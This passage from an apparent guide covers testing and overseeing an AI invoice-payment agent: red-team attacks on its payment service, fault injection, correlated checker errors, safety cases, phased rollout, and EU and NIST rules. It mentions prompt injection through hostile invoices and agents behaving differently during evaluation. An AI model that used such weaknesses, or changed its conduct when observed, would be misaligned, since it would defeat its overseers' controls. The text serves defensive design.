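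The invoice company can avoid part of this uncertainty by assuming that the attack on the model has already succeeded. Testers take the agent's place and send whatever requests they like to the payment service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports this approach, arguing that the components that enforce security must withstand hostile use by the model. The testers should know the design and the rules, because a real attacker may learn them.

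Test results are more useful when they record who attacked the system, what they knew, how long they had and what they obtained, rather than the percentage of attacks blocked. For example, "two outside testers who had read the code tried for ten days and could not pay an unregistered account" shows a manager roughly how much effort the protection withstood.

### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that engineers use it widely because they can control the conditions and repeat them. Chaos engineering is fault injection in live systems, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces it to Netflix's "Simian Army".

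Researchers now apply the method to AI agents. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a program that gives agents wrong content, late replies and badly formed data from their tools. The paper concludes that increasing a model's scale does not make it fault tolerant, so the invoice company should not expect a larger model to cope with broken tools by itself.

The company could begin with these faults, using a simulated bank.

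| Fault | What should happen | What would reveal a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one checker | The missing vote counts as a refusal | Payments continue on the other checker's approval |
| Report a total of $200,000 for a $2,000 order | The payment service refuses the request | The service pays, or accepts a later retry |
| Put a false bank account in the supplier register | The service holds the first payment until a clerk has called the supplier | The money goes out without a call |
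| Cut the connection just after the bank receives a payment | The service asks the bank what happened | The bank receives the payment twice |
| Withdraw the human reviewer for a day | Large payments wait, and a manager gets an alert | Payments go out at the deadline, or nobody notices the queue |

For each fault, the testers record whether the system reached its safe state, how long that took, how much money left in the meantime and whether anyone got an alert. A fault that causes no alert deserves attention even if no money moved, because a second fault may occur before anyone fixes the first. Testing faults in pairs can show what happens then, but eight components make 28 pairs, so the company might test only pairs that share a server, a supplier or an administrator.

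*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that keeps paired records of normal and faulty runs, which makes it easier to see what the fault changed. The company also needs repeated runs where the response depends on a model, because ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Withdrawing the reviewer tests what happens when nobody is there, but not whether a reviewer who is there approves requests without looking. The company can test for that by adding forged requests to the clerk's queue. If clerks catch 45 of 50, the true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. Seeing false requests more often also makes clerks more alert, so the company should keep adding forgeries after the test, or the measured rate will soon be out of date.

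### Measuring shared failures

The company also needs to know whether its checkers miss the same invoices. In the earlier example, two models were each wrong on 100 of 10,000 past invoices, and both were wrong on ten. To find how many shared errors to expect by chance, Nogueira and colleagues multiply the two error counts and divide by the number of tests, which gives one here. Two shared errors would be unremarkable, but chance alone would produce four or more only about 2% of the time, so ten is strong evidence that the models tend to be wrong on the same invoices.

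The next step is to find out whether this is only because the same invoices are difficult for both models. Suppose 90 of each model's 100 errors fall among the 1,000 most difficult invoices. Chance would then produce 90 × 90 / 1,000, or about eight, shared errors in that group, so difficulty would explain most of the ten shared errors. Replacing one model with another that has trouble with the same invoices would achieve little, and sending those invoices to a clerk would probably help more. If the shared errors were spread evenly instead, a model from a different family would be the better remedy.

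The other measure from Nogueira and colleagues' study, the share of the possible gain that a group of models achieves, can overstate the protection when the individual models are accurate. If all the errors in the example are wrongful approvals and both models must approve, adding the second model cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. If the models' errors were independent, the rate would fall to 0.01%. The company gets 91% of the possible gain, but ten times as many false invoices pass as with independent checkers. It should therefore also report the number of shared errors.

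The same count works for a checker and a clerk, if both review the same forgeries without seeing each other's decisions.

### A safety case for the invoice agent

A safety case is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A useful one also states the assumptions behind each claim and what would refute it. The company's case might include the following claims, with illustrative results.

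| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot pay an unregistered account | Outside testers sent requests directly to the payment service and failed | The agent has no other route to the bank | One such payment, in a test or on a bank statement |
| The agent cannot pay out more than $200,000 in any 60 minutes | Testers sent many requests at once, including across the hour | All agents share one ceiling | Any 60-minute period above the ceiling |
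| Fewer than one ordinary payment in 10,000 is wrong | 30,000 past invoices without an error | Future invoices resemble past ones | Four or more errors in the next 10,000 |
| Any single component can fail without causing a wrong payment | Fault injection on every component | Components fail one at a time | A wrong payment during a test or an outage |
| Clerks catch at least three-quarters of forged large payments | They caught 45 of 50 | Real forgeries are no better than the test ones | A clearly lower rate in a later test |

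The claim about the ceiling is the most valuable because it holds whatever the agent does. The claim about ordinary errors covers only honest invoices. One error would not refute that claim, but the company would then have too little evidence to keep making it.

Testing whether the payment service follows its rules cannot show that the rules are right. A rule that allows freight charges of up to 80% of an order, when the company meant 8%, would pass every such test. Someone in the accounts department should therefore write examples of payments that ought to pass and payments that ought to fail, without looking at the rules first.

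The people who write a safety case usually want the system to launch, and may look mainly for evidence that supports their case. The company should ask someone who did not build the system to try to refute the case, and give that person the power to delay the launch.

### Watching the live system and repeating the tests

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend introducing agents in phases and evaluating them continuously to decide when to extend or withdraw their access. The invoice agent might only propose payments for the first month, then pay invoices of up to $2,000, and later pay invoices up to the $20,000 cap. The company should decide beforehand which results would move the agent back a phase, because managers who have come to rely on it will find reasons to keep it running.

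The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Test invoices should therefore arrive through the live mailbox and look like real ones. The payment service can recognise them from a list the agent cannot see, and block them after recording the decision. The company should also have someone compare the bank statement with the payment service's records every day. A payment that appears only on the statement must have bypassed the service, and testing the service would not reveal that.

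When the company changes the model, it has to repeat the tests on past invoices, the count of shared errors and any fault tests that depend on the model's response. When it adds a tool, it has to retrace the paths from outside text, and when it widens a permission, it has to recalculate the worst-case loss. Most evidence about the payment service still applies after a model change, which is a practical advantage of keeping limits in ordinary code. But a much more capable model might find a flaw in the service that the previous one could not, so the direct attacks on the service are worth repeating too.

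### What the EU and US rules require

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the fields the Act covers. Paying suppliers is not on that list, so the duties probably don't apply to the invoice agent, but they could apply to an agent that assesses loan applicants or helps run a power grid.

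The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the Act's requirements for robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require a second model or any particular design. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, the law firm's reproduction of an explanatory passage of the Act, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it encounters certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries. The payment ceilings and automatic stops described earlier would fit this description.

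Article 15 also requires protection against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered components, leaks of confidential data and inputs designed to cause model errors. The article does not name prompt injection, but a hostile invoice seems to fit the last category. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy, but the article sets no maximum failure rate.

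The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. It requires two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that conventional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. Checking that a stop button exists is much easier than checking that a tired reviewer would press it.

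None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also confirms that a product that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

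In the United States, NIST is preparing overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, used the term "AI" until an executive order changed the government's terminology. As of 20 October 2026, the page still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed use cases, and its only documents were a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI from January 2026. Until the agent overlays appear, a company that wants to follow NIST has to work out for itself how the general controls apply to its agent.
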